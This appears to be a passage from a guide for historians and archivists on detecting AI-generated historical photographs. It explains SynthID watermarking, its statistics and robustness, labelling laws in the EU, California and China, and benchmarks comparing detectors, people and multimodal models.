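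The trust list gives C2PA considerable power over whose signatures the public sees as reliable. Zellner and colleagues report that cultural institutions have been cautious about C2PA because it has close ties to Adobe and because they have less influence on it than advertising, news and commerce do. Zellner and colleagues still recommend it because the infrastructure exists and many companies support it. Lueg, Nichols and Twidale argue that galleries, libraries, archives and museums should guide or even oversee such systems. National archives and libraries could run their own trust list, which checking tools could use alongside C2PA's. An archive would then be listed because other archives know its work, and a small museum would not have to satisfy rules written for camera makers and software companies.

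## Watermarks in generated images and the laws that require them

On 20 November 2026 a Bluesky user posted a black-and-white picture of Hitler, Mussolini and Emperor Hirohito of Japan sitting close together and laughing, above a picture of Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping sitting the same way. *FAKE Photo of Trump, Putin and Xi Resembles FAKE Picture of Hitler* (2026), a Lead Stories fact check from the same day, reported that both were fake. OpenAI's public verification tool had found SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, hidden in the pixels of each.

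Two days later, Wannenmacher (2026) reported the same result for the supposed archive photograph in *Hitler, Mussolini und Hirohito*, and added that the tool found no Content Credential. OpenAI puts both a Content Credential and a watermark in its images, so an upload probably removed the credential but left the watermark.

The day before, the same fact-checkers had examined a picture of Xi, Putin and Trump posed like the Allied leaders at Yalta in 1945. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo of Xi, Putin and Trump Resembling Yalta Image* (2026) reports that one detector rated it 88 percent likely to be AI-generated and another gave a confidence of 100 percent. Such detectors base their estimates on a picture's appearance, and neither figure measures how often they mislabel genuine photographs as AI-generated. A watermark is stronger evidence because software checks for a specific signal that a known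 company added, and the company can measure how rarely that signal appears by accident.

The watermark also gives a rough date. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was adding SynthID to its images, so the Axis picture had very probably passed through OpenAI's software within the previous six months.

The watermark does not prove that the three men never met, because someone could have used ChatGPT to edit a genuine photograph. The case against a meeting rests on historical evidence. Lead Stories found no record of all three men together. Wannenmacher consulted the Japanese imperial household's biography of Hirohito, which lists trips to Europe in 1921, when he was crown prince, and in 1971. He concedes that a short biography cannot rule out a photograph, but nobody has named a photographer, place or date for this one either.

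### Hiding a signal in a picture

A simple scheme, which is not SynthID's real design, shows how software can read a mark that people cannot see. The software randomly divides the 262,144 pixels of a 512-by-512 picture into 32 groups of 8,192 and gives each pixel a secret sign, plus or minus. To write a 1 into a group, it makes each plus pixel one step brighter, on a scale from 0 to 255, and each minus pixel one step darker. To write a 0, it does the reverse. A change of one step is too small to notice.

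To read a group, the software works out how much brighter or darker than average each pixel is, multiplies that by the pixel's sign and averages the results. The light and dark areas of the picture itself mostly cancel out, because the signs are random. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the picture leaves a remainder of about

50 / √8,192 ≈ 0.55

while the mark contributes +1 or −1. The reader therefore gets each bit right about 96.5 percent of the time, which is about 31 of the 32 bits.

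This scheme fails as soon as someone crops or rotates the picture, because the software no longer knows which pixel belongs to which group. Google's system avoids the problem by using two neural networks, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe. An encoder, *f*, takes a finished picture *x* and returns an almost identical one. A decoder, *g*, gives any picture a score for whether the mark is present. Engineers train the two together to make this as small as possible:

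average error of *g* on *T*(*f*(*x*)) and on *T*(*x*), with the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) at most *ε*

Here *T* is a random change such as a crop, a rotation or compression. The decoder has to recognise marked pictures after such changes without flagging unmarked ones changed in the same way. A larger *ε* allows a stronger mark, but people may start to see it. During development, team members tried to pick out the marked version from a side-by-side pair. The team wanted their success rate to be close to 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

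The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any generator. The version that Gowal and colleagues tested also stores 136 bits (17 bytes), enough for an identification number but not for a caption.

### How the threshold sets the false positive rate

Compression and editing damage some of a watermark's bits, so a detector has to allow some errors or it will miss many marked pictures. If it allows too many, it will find watermarks in unmarked pictures.

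In the 32-bit scheme, suppose that each bit read from an unmarked picture is right or wrong by chance, like a fair coin. The software accepts a picture if at most 4 of the 32 bits are wrong. The number of 32-bit patterns that pass is

C(32,0) + C(32,1) + C(32,2) + C(32,3) + C(32,4) = 1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449

There are 2³² ≈ 4.29 billion possible patterns, so an unmarked picture matches by chance about once in 104,000. Other thresholds give these results:

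| Wrong bits allowed | Unmarked pictures that match by chance | Marked, unedited pictures that the software finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 32 percent |
| 2 | 1 in 8 million | 90 percent |
| 4 | 1 in 104,000 | 99.5 percent |
| 6 | 1 in 3,700 | More than 99.9 percent |

A false-match rate of one in 104,000 pictures is negligible for a single doubtful photograph, but a search engine that checked 10 million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 100.

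Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits in real systems do not behave like fair coins, so nobody should calculate a real system's false positive rate this way. They prefer to run the decoder on a large set of pictures known to be unmarked. If *k* of *n* such pictures score at least as high as the doubtful one, the probability of so high a score by accident is at most about

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

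If none of 99,999 unmarked pictures scores as high as the picture being tested, the estimated chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000. Supporting a claim of one false alarm in a million would take about a million test pictures.

This guarantee holds only if the test pictures resemble the ones people later check. Scans of old prints have scratches, grain and the dot patterns of newspaper printing, and the decoder might react differently to these than to modern photographs. Archives would need a false positive rate measured on such scans, but Google does not seem to have published one.

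### Who adds SynthID and who can look for it

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. By October 2025 Google had used it to watermark more than ten billion images and video frames, and Gowal and colleagues write that it covers all of Google's AI-generated imagery.

OpenAI adopted it on 19 May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also introduced the verification tool that later exposed the Axis picture. However, according to OpenAI's help page, the API does not mark images from some models that the company plans to withdraw soon, including gpt-image-1.5, and coverage varies for OpenAI models that customers use through Microsoft's Azure.

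At first, fact-checkers had to try each company's tool separately. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* describes a small test in July 2026 in which Google's chatbot Gemini did not detect a ChatGPT image and OpenAI's tool did not detect images from Gemini, although both companies used SynthID. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, and that support for Apple is due soon.

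### What the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common changes, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting for each. They set the threshold so that, on average, the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures after the severe changes. The table shows how many marked pictures it still found:

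| Kind of change | Random strength | Most severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Overlaid text and logos | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Image quality | 99.99 percent | 99.99 percent |
| Noise | 99.98 percent | 99.96 percent |
| Shape and position, such as rotation | 99.98 percent | 99.97 percent |
| Several changes combined | 99.96 percent | 98.06 percent |
| All changes | 99.98 percent | 99.72 percent |

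The best competing system found 90.6 percent overall and 83.4 percent after the most severe changes. All the pictures in this table measured 512 by 512 pixels. In another test, which used photographs at their original sizes (smaller on average), SynthID-O found more than 97 percent after the severe changes. These are excellent results, but Google tested its own product and chose which changes to include and how severe to make them.

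Compression presumably belongs to the image quality group, where the mark almost always survived. A screenshot usually combines some resizing, compression and cropping, so the row for combined changes is probably the best guide to its effect. The evidence from everyday use is mixed. A hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell kept its watermark after people shared screenshots of it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. In eWeek's small test, OpenAI's tool recognised a ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it. OpenAI's help page lists screenshots both among the changes that the mark should withstand and among those that may make it harder to detect.

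Conversion to grey matters more for fake archive photographs than for most other pictures, but the published results have no separate figure for it. In the simple 32-bit scheme the mark would survive, because making red, green and blue each one step brighter also makes the grey one step brighter. If the scheme changed only the blue, the grey would change by 0.11 of a step under the common conversion formula, and the mark would almost vanish. SynthID's perfect score for colour changes suggests that it does not have this weakness.

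A picture generated in black and white may be harder to watermark. Gowal and colleagues call such images "tricky", because a change in the pixels is easier to see when there is little colour to hide it. They class them with logos and pixel art as "corner cases", in which the mark may be fragile or difficult to hide. The 10,000 photographs in their robustness test came from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly colour pictures, so the 99.98 percent figure may be too optimistic for a generated "photograph from 1943". The Axis picture shows that a mark can survive in a black-and-white image on social media, but one example is not enough to estimate how often marks fail.

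There seems to be no published figure for how well SynthID survives printing and rescanning. Printers replace pixels with dots of ink, and scanners add blur and a slight rotation. Other researchers designed a watermark called StegaStamp for physical prints, so a mark can survive on paper. But when Gowal and colleagues had people inspect marked pictures, StegaStamp produced more visible flaws than any other system they tested. An archive that receives a suspicious print should examine the paper and not expect much from a watermark check on the scan.

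Someone may also deliberately remove or forge a mark. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. For historians, forgery could be the worse problem, since a false mark on a genuine photograph of an atrocity would give deniers apparent proof that AI made it. As one defence, Google has explored storing a fingerprint of each picture it generates. A genuine photograph with a forged mark would then have no matching fingerprint. However, a company may keep the fingerprints only for a limited time because of storage costs and false matches.

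### What a positive result leaves open

A genuine photograph can carry an AI watermark, so Simons goes too far in writing that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. In late 2026 a genuine photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father turned out to contain an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that someone had digitally altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy, and that a version without AI later became available.

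OpenAI correctly states on its help page that a mark does not show "whether, or to what extent" its tools generated or edited a picture. Yet its verification tool displayed the message "Generated with OpenAI tools" for the Axis picture, although the watermark alone could not distinguish generating from editing. Wannenmacher wrote more precisely that someone had generated or edited the picture with OpenAI's tools.

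This ambiguity will cause trouble for family historians and archives. When a relative asked Gemini to clean up the 1885 portrait of Margaret Thompson, the result presumably received a SynthID mark. A checking tool would return the same result for that portrait as for a generated image of a woman who never existed. If the family then lost the original, the mark could lead later researchers to dismiss the only surviving picture of a real person. Archives that use AI for restoration should keep the untouched scan and publish it beside the restored version.

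Some positive results may be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. These five cases do not establish an error rate, and the people who posted the images could have been mistaken, since some editing software uses AI without making this obvious.

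Gemini has produced clearer errors. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a picture the White House had posted. Gemini first reported marks from Google's AI, but in the third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the picture. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, later found that Gemini could give contradictory answers about the same video file, apparently because it mixed up results within one conversation. The fault may lie in the chatbot, which has to put the detector's result into words, rather than in the watermark. Either way, a historian should use a dedicated checking site, submit one file at a time and save the result.

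The historian should also check the oldest available copy, because each new upload can weaken the mark. For example, Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) relied on the earliest versions of a fake photograph of the German chancellor Friedrich Merz with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Those versions contained a mark from Google's AI and document numbers that matched nothing in the US Justice Department's files.

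### Why a missing mark does not clear a picture

A genuine photograph from 1943 has no SynthID mark unless someone has processed a copy with AI, but many fakes have no mark either. Image generators were in wide use for years before OpenAI adopted SynthID, and images made in those years are still circulating. Many companies do not use SynthID. Open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion are a more lasting problem, because users control the software and can skip any watermarking step the developer adds.

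OpenAI warns in its instructions for programmers that a picture with a "not detected" result may still be AI-generated, whether by OpenAI's tools or another company's.

How much a negative result is worth depends on the share of fakes with a readable mark. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake before the check, and that genuine photographs never have a mark. If a share *s* of the fakes has one, the probability that an unmarked picture is genuine is

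1 / (1 + (1 − *s*))

With *s* at 20 percent, this is 56 percent, hardly better than before the check. It rises to 67 percent if half the fakes have a readable mark, and to 91 percent if nine in ten do. Laws that make more companies mark their images could therefore make negative results more informative, but only for fakes created after the laws take effect.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has two rules that matter for fake photographs. The first, Article 50(2), requires providers, the companies that put image generators on the EU market, to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but the law does not prescribe a particular technology.

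This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems released on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to allow the extra four months. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. Meta extended its own labelling rule to still images on 2 December, the day the grace period ended.

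The Act exempts software that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. A tool that removes dust from a scan would probably qualify, but one that redraws a face should not. Companies will have to decide when restoration software does more than assist, and archives face the same question when they separate AI-assisted pictures from AI-modified ones.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI for more than personal, non-professional purposes, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. For works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. According to Usercentrics, which sells compliance software,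 these duties have applied since August 2026.

Someone who earns money from fake Auschwitz scenes on Facebook is probably a deployer. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if the output is used inside it, so a page owner in Pakistan is legally required to disclose that the images are fake. But a European regulator would struggle to identify that person or collect a fine. Providers are easier to pursue, and a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

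A portrait of an invented victim may resemble no existing person, so it may fall outside the definition of a deepfake. The Digital Services Act leaves much the same gap. Article 50(2) closes it, because a provider must mark the portrait whoever it shows.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Where feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Providers must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. A 2025 amendment delayed these duties from January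 to 2 August 2026. Each violation can cost a provider $5,000, and each day of a violation counts separately.

The date in the hidden disclosure is the most useful item for historians. If a picture captioned 1943 has a hidden disclosure dated September 2026, no one needs to analyze the uniforms or shadows, although someone would still have to check whether the picture was made from a real photograph. The visible label is less helpful because the provider only has to offer it, and a page owner who wants to deceive people can decline.

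China's rules go further on visible labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued measures that have applied since 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. AI services must put a visible label on realistic generated images that could mislead the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the service's name or code and a number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks in the picture itself but do not require them. A service may supply a picture without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record for at least six months.

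Platforms in China must also check pictures for the hidden label and tell users what they find. If there is no label but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the picture as suspected AI content. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and the measures forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
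| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generators | Machine-readable marking | In force, since 2 December for older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users | Disclosure of deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| California, AI companies | Providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool | In force since August 2026 |
| California, platforms | Large online platforms and sites that host models | Keep and show provenance data; offer only models that add the disclosure | From January 2027 |
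| California, cameras | Makers of new cameras and phones | Option to sign pictures | From January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Visible labels and metadata | In force since September 2025 |

The Chinese measures rely mainly on metadata, which most Western platforms remove when someone uploads a picture. A fake from a Chinese service could therefore reach Facebook without its hidden label. California's coming rule for platforms will protect the label only if the label follows a widely adopted standard.

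Open-weight models are harder to regulate. The EU's marking duty applies to open-source systems too, and from January 2027 California will bar websites from knowingly offering generators that do not add the hidden disclosure. The California rule could make unmarked models harder to find, but it will not affect the copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded years ago, which can keep producing unmarked synthetic photographs of the 1940s.

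## AI-image detectors and the trained eye

If a picture has no watermark and no signed record, software can only examine its pixels. A detector is a classifier that estimates from those pixels whether AI made the picture. It usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and labels the picture AI-generated if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5. Detectors do well on the kinds of pictures they were trained on, but they miss many of the fakes that circulate online. Old photographs are probably among the hardest pictures for them.

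### What a detector learns

Early image generators made visible mistakes, such as mismatched shadows. As these became rarer, researchers turned to traces that people cannot see, according to *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024), a review of the field. One such trace comes from the way a generator builds a picture. Stable Diffusion, for example, composes a 512-by-512-pixel picture on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and a second network, the decoder, expands each cell into a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Because the decoder repeats the same operations everywhere, it tends to leave a faint pattern that recurs every 8 pixels. Software can detect this pattern by measuring how much of the picture's variation occurs at each spacing.

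Cameras leave traces too. Each pixel on a sensor responds to light slightly differently, so all pictures from one camera share a faint noise pattern. *The Hydra Problem*, an ImageWhisperer blog post by the maker of a detection tool, explains that the pattern breaks at the edge when someone pastes a person from one photograph into another. A detector that looks only for signs of AI will miss such a composite, because both parts are genuine photographs.

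Other detectors rely on the content of a picture, such as the outline of a hand, according to *CO-SPY* (2025). Many of these start from a large vision model such as CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, that describe its content and style. In the simplest design, the detector's developers only have to find a weight *w* for each number and a constant *b*:

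score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) found that CLIP-based detectors gave higher scores to clean, carefully composed and polished pictures than to messy ones. This is a reasonable way to catch a typical commercial AI picture, but a studio portrait from the 1930s is also clean and carefully composed, and a forger imitating a worn print makes the picture messy on purpose.

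To find the weights, developers give the software many genuine and generated pictures and adjust it until it separates the two groups. It may separate them by something irrelevant. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, demonstrated this with 800 genuine photographs and 800 matching fakes. They trained one detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, and another on uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes. Then they compressed new pictures by different amounts and measured the shift in each score:

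shift = score of the compressed picture − score of the original

When the detector was trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, compression lowered the average score by 0.49 for genuine pictures and 0.57 for fakes, about half the scale. When only the fakes in the training data were compressed, compression raised the average score by 0.62 for genuine pictures and 0.25 for fakes. Both detectors had partly learned to recognise compression instead of AI.

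### Why old photographs are difficult

JPEG compression also works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so it can hide or imitate the decoder's pattern. The regular dots of a printed newspaper picture may cause similar confusion.

Camera noise is not much help either, because film has no sensor. A scan of a genuine print has the scanner's noise pattern, but so does a scan of an AI-generated picture printed on paper. A Soviet retoucher's composite from the 1930s would also have an unbroken pattern if an archive scanned it as a single print. Noise analysis could still reveal later changes to the scan, unless compression has destroyed the noise.

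Removing colour affects detectors in different ways. Ricker and colleagues converted colour pictures to grey and ran them through six published detectors, and only one kept its accuracy. One tended to flag genuine grey photographs as fake, while two others tended to pass grey fakes as genuine. The researchers suggest that one of those two was trained on genuine photographs that included black-and-white ones, and so learned to treat a lack of colour as a sign of authenticity. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found that conversion to grey only slightly blurred the difference between human-made and AI-generated pictures in CLIP's embeddings, but it tested artworks.

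A digital photograph converted to grey has no grain, scratches or fading. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) came closer to reproducing this damage in *REALIS*. They collected 1.43 million pictures, some real and some from 42 generators, and altered the test pictures with random combinations of 35 changes, including noise, blur and repeated compression. They measured each detector by the probability that it scores a random fake higher than a random genuine photograph, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

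On the hardest set, the best specialised detector scored 0.550 as released by its developers, and the best one that the researchers retrained on their own data scored 0.752. The detector RINE, which had scored 0.973 on an older benchmark, scored 0.443, slightly worse than guessing. Noise, blur and mixed recompression were among the most damaging kinds of processing, and a grainy photograph scanned from a newspaper and uploaded to Facebook may have all three. Processing also made the detectors flag more genuine photographs.

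Restored scans are a different problem because AI has changed them. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for the media-rating company NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) used AI tools to improve the lighting and blur parts of the background in 15 genuine news photographs. Five commercial detectors labelled between 27 and 93 percent of the edited images as AI-generated. The co-founder of one of the detector companies, ScamAI, said that even minor enhancements leave a trace. The audit used modern photographs, but software that removes scratches or sharpens a face probably leaves similar traces. A detector could therefore flag a restored family portrait, as could a watermark check.

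Nobody seems to have published a benchmark of detectors on archival photographs. An archive could help to build one fairly cheaply. Its scans from before 2014 are certainly not AI-generated, and a current generator could produce a counterpart to each from its caption. Researchers would have to give both groups the same grain, damage and compression, or the detectors could again be separating them by their processing.

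### Circulating fakes and unfamiliar generators

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is the best recent test of detectors on fakes that people actually encountered. It tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures, mostly from fact-checks and news reports, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Eight of the detectors were general-purpose multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures, and six were multimodal models that researchers had adapted for forensic work.

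| Detectors | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten conventional detectors, average | 27.6 percent | 11.6 percent |
| Six forensic multimodal models, average | 38.7 percent | 17.8 percent |
| Eight general-purpose models, average | 51.9 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best overall | 60.0 percent | 1.6 percent |

The conventional detectors did much better on earlier benchmarks. One averaged 95 percent accuracy across eight of them, with fake and genuine images weighted equally, but only 60.6 percent on this one. The genuine photographs came mainly from modern news sites, so the last column does not show how often these detectors would flag a scan of a photograph from 1943.

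The collection includes at least one fake old photograph, a black-and-white picture of a baby seat outside a car, which had circulated as historical. Fifteen of the 24 detectors classified it as real. Snopes had exposed it by checking for the SynthID watermark.

Part of the general-purpose models' lead came from reading the surrounding post. When Yu and colleagues cropped 12 posts, removing both a sign of AI, such as a watermark, and text about the claim, the share of these fakes the models caught fell by an average of 45 percentage points. Some of the pictures, or articles exposing them, may also have been in the models' training data. The models would have neither advantage with an unpublished picture from a family album.

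Small edits were even harder to detect. For 20 edited pictures, the researchers had the original photograph, and a detector passed only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. Most detectors accepted both versions in 17 of the 20 pairs, and the best detector got 8 pairs right. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 detectors told the two versions apart. Adding a smile to an S-21 portrait is about as small a change, so a detector is unlikely to find it.

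Detectors are also less accurate on images from generators that are missing from their training data. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, a benchmark from February 2026, the best open-source detector averaged 75.0 percent accuracy across several datasets. Average accuracy was 18 to 30 percent on pictures from newer generators such as Midjourney v7 and Firefly v4.

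Commercial tools are not clearly better. Blachez and colleagues also ran the 15 unaltered news photographs through the five detectors, which wrongly flagged them in 10 of 75 tests (13.3 percent). ScamAI made six of the errors, while Hive and Sightengine made none. Passing only 15 photographs is weak evidence that those two tools are reliable, since a tool that wrongly flags 18 percent of photographs would still pass all 15 about one time in 20. Sightengine also detected only 5 of 15 pictures that the auditors had heavily altered with AI.

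The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* found a similar weakness in the detectors it tried, which were better at recognising real pictures than fakes. Most failed to flag an altered photograph the White House had posted of an arrested woman.

### A thousand fakes in a million photographs

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms in an archive, because almost everything in an archive is genuine. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 pictures contains 1,000 fakes, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine photographs. It will flag

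0.90 × 1,000 = 900 fakes

and

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 genuine photographs.

The share of flagged pictures that are fake is therefore

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 percent

More than nine in ten flagged pictures are genuine, and the detector still misses 100 fakes. A historian who spent an hour on each flagged picture would need between six and seven years to check them all.

| Fakes caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Flagged fakes | False alarms | Share of flagged pictures that are fake |
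| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 percent | 1.57 percent | 600 | 15,684 | 4 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 900 | 9,990 | 8 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.1 percent | 900 | 999 | 47 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.01 percent | 900 | 100 | 90 percent |

The first row uses Gemini-3.8-Flash's results on circulating fakes. Reducing the false positive rate helps far more than catching the last few fakes, so an archive should set a much stricter threshold than 0.5 and accept missing more fakes. It would also have to measure the false positive rate on its own scans, because a rate of 1 percent on news photographs could easily be 5 percent on scratched prints.

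The same detector would be very useful on a Facebook page where 80 of every 100 historical pictures are fake, because 99.7 percent of the pictures it flagged there would be fake. A detector's result means little without some idea of how common fakes are where the picture was found.

If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, requiring both to flag a picture would catch 810 fakes and leave about 100 false alarms. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same grain or compression can mislead both. An archive would do better to follow an alarm with a different kind of test, such as a search for the earliest copy.

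### How well people do

People's accuracy varies widely with the pictures they are shown. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures and real photographs, and they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake faces, and in many of them untrained people also did little better than chance. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), however, participants identified 76 percent of AI-generated pictures and 74 percent of real photographs. Some AI-generated pictures fooled almost nobody, but participants identified no real photograph nearly as reliably, perhaps because a photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real.

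The highest recent figure comes from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,667 adults were right 85 percent of the time. Accuracy fell from about 88 percent among people in their twenties to about 66 percent among those in their sixties. The test was easier than judging an unfamiliar picture on Facebook, because participants first practised on four pictures and were told the answers to those, and all the fakes came from two generators as they were in July 2025.

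Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 multimodal models. In June 2026 the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 92.8 percent. Another, Claude Fable 5, caught every fake but also called 22.7 percent of the real photographs AI-generated. An archive that used it with the same instructions would wrongly flag more than 200,000 of every million real photographs, assuming that old photographs were no harder for it than modern portraits. The human participants made the two kinds of error about equally often.

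Training can help a little. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a 2024 test of US government analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7, so the true gain could be very small. Such a gain is useful to an archive because it means fewer real photographs are mistaken for synthetic ones.

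None of these studies appears to have tested historians on old photographs. According to an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, Marina Amaral, an artist who colours black-and-white photographs, and Jo Teeuwissen, a Dutch historian who debunks false history online, believed in 2024 that they could still recognise fake historical pictures by eye. Nobody measured whether they were right, and Teeuwissen thought it was "only a matter of time" before fakes became hard to detect this way.

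For the most part, a trained eye can no longer tell careful fakes from photographs. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people detected far fewer pictures from more advanced generators. An experienced specialist may still recognise most of the fakes on Facebook, because their makers put in little effort. But a historian who finds nothing wrong with a picture can no longer treat that as good evidence that it is a photograph.

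### Glitches and historical errors

Amaral and Teeuwissen relied mostly on flaws in the image to recognize AI-generated photographs. AFP's story mentions extra fingers, a plane without a propeller and compositions that are too perfect. Teeuwissen added that in a real photograph something is usually out of focus, or somebody looks silly by accident.

Developers can see that a hand has six fingers and train the next model to avoid it, so such glitches become rarer. A user can also ask for a badly framed picture with one person blinking. Video still has more obvious flaws. In July 2026 DW pointed to zombie-like movements in a supposed film of ancient Pompeii and to a soldier's unnatural movement in the animated Iwo Jima photograph. An apparent glitch in an old photograph can also mislead, because a hand that moved during a long exposure may appear to have too many fingers.

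A synthetic photograph can contain historical errors even when it has no visual flaws, such as malformed hands. The railway line into the Birkenau camp was finished only in May 1944, and earlier transports stopped outside the camp. A picture captioned "Birkenau, 1943" that shows prisoners leaving a train beside the barracks is wrong. An image generator could easily make this mistake, since the most famous photographs of arrivals show the later ramp. Similarly, American soldiers in a picture dated 1918 should not be wearing the rounded M1 helmet, which the US army adopted in 1941.

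These errors will probably persist in AI images longer than extra fingers, because most users and developers do not notice them. Finding them takes somebody who knows the uniforms, buildings or machines, or knows where to look them up. The simplest cases need no specialist. The historian Sebastian Kubon told DW that viewers should first ask whether video existed at the time, which is enough to reject the film of Pompeii.

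A historical error shows that the picture or its caption is wrong, but not that AI made the picture. A helmet from the wrong period can also appear in a film still or in a genuine photograph with the wrong date. Experts and amateurs can also be wrong about what is out of place. In 2010 a 1941 photograph of a bridge reopening in British Columbia became famous online because one man's sunglasses and clothes looked decades too modern. The photograph was genuine, and people could already buy sunglasses and clothes like his at the time.

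### Multimodal models as checkers

A multimodal model has learned from pictures and a great deal of text about history, so it could in principle notice a historically inaccurate helmet. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the closest test of this so far. It used AI to add a modern object, such as a drone or a golf cart, to each of 1,600 genuine photographs from eight countries, dated between 1870 and 1929. It then tested 18 models on two separate questions: whether the object was in the picture, and whether the scene fitted the stated country and period.

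The table covers only altered pictures in which the model or person correctly identified the object, and shows how often they then rejected the scene as inconsistent with the period.

| | Altered scenes rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 percent |
| People | 88.9 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 percent |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 percent |
| CogVLM2, the best open model | 63.7 percent |

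A model could identify a drone in a picture and still accept the scene as France before 1920. On average, the 18 models rejected 59.9 percent of scenes with helicopters but only 20.1 percent of those with traffic cones, although they identified both objects in more than nine out of ten cases. When the researchers added objects that suited the period, the four commercial models accepted between 84 and almost 100 percent of the scenes, so the models were not simply rejecting every edited picture.

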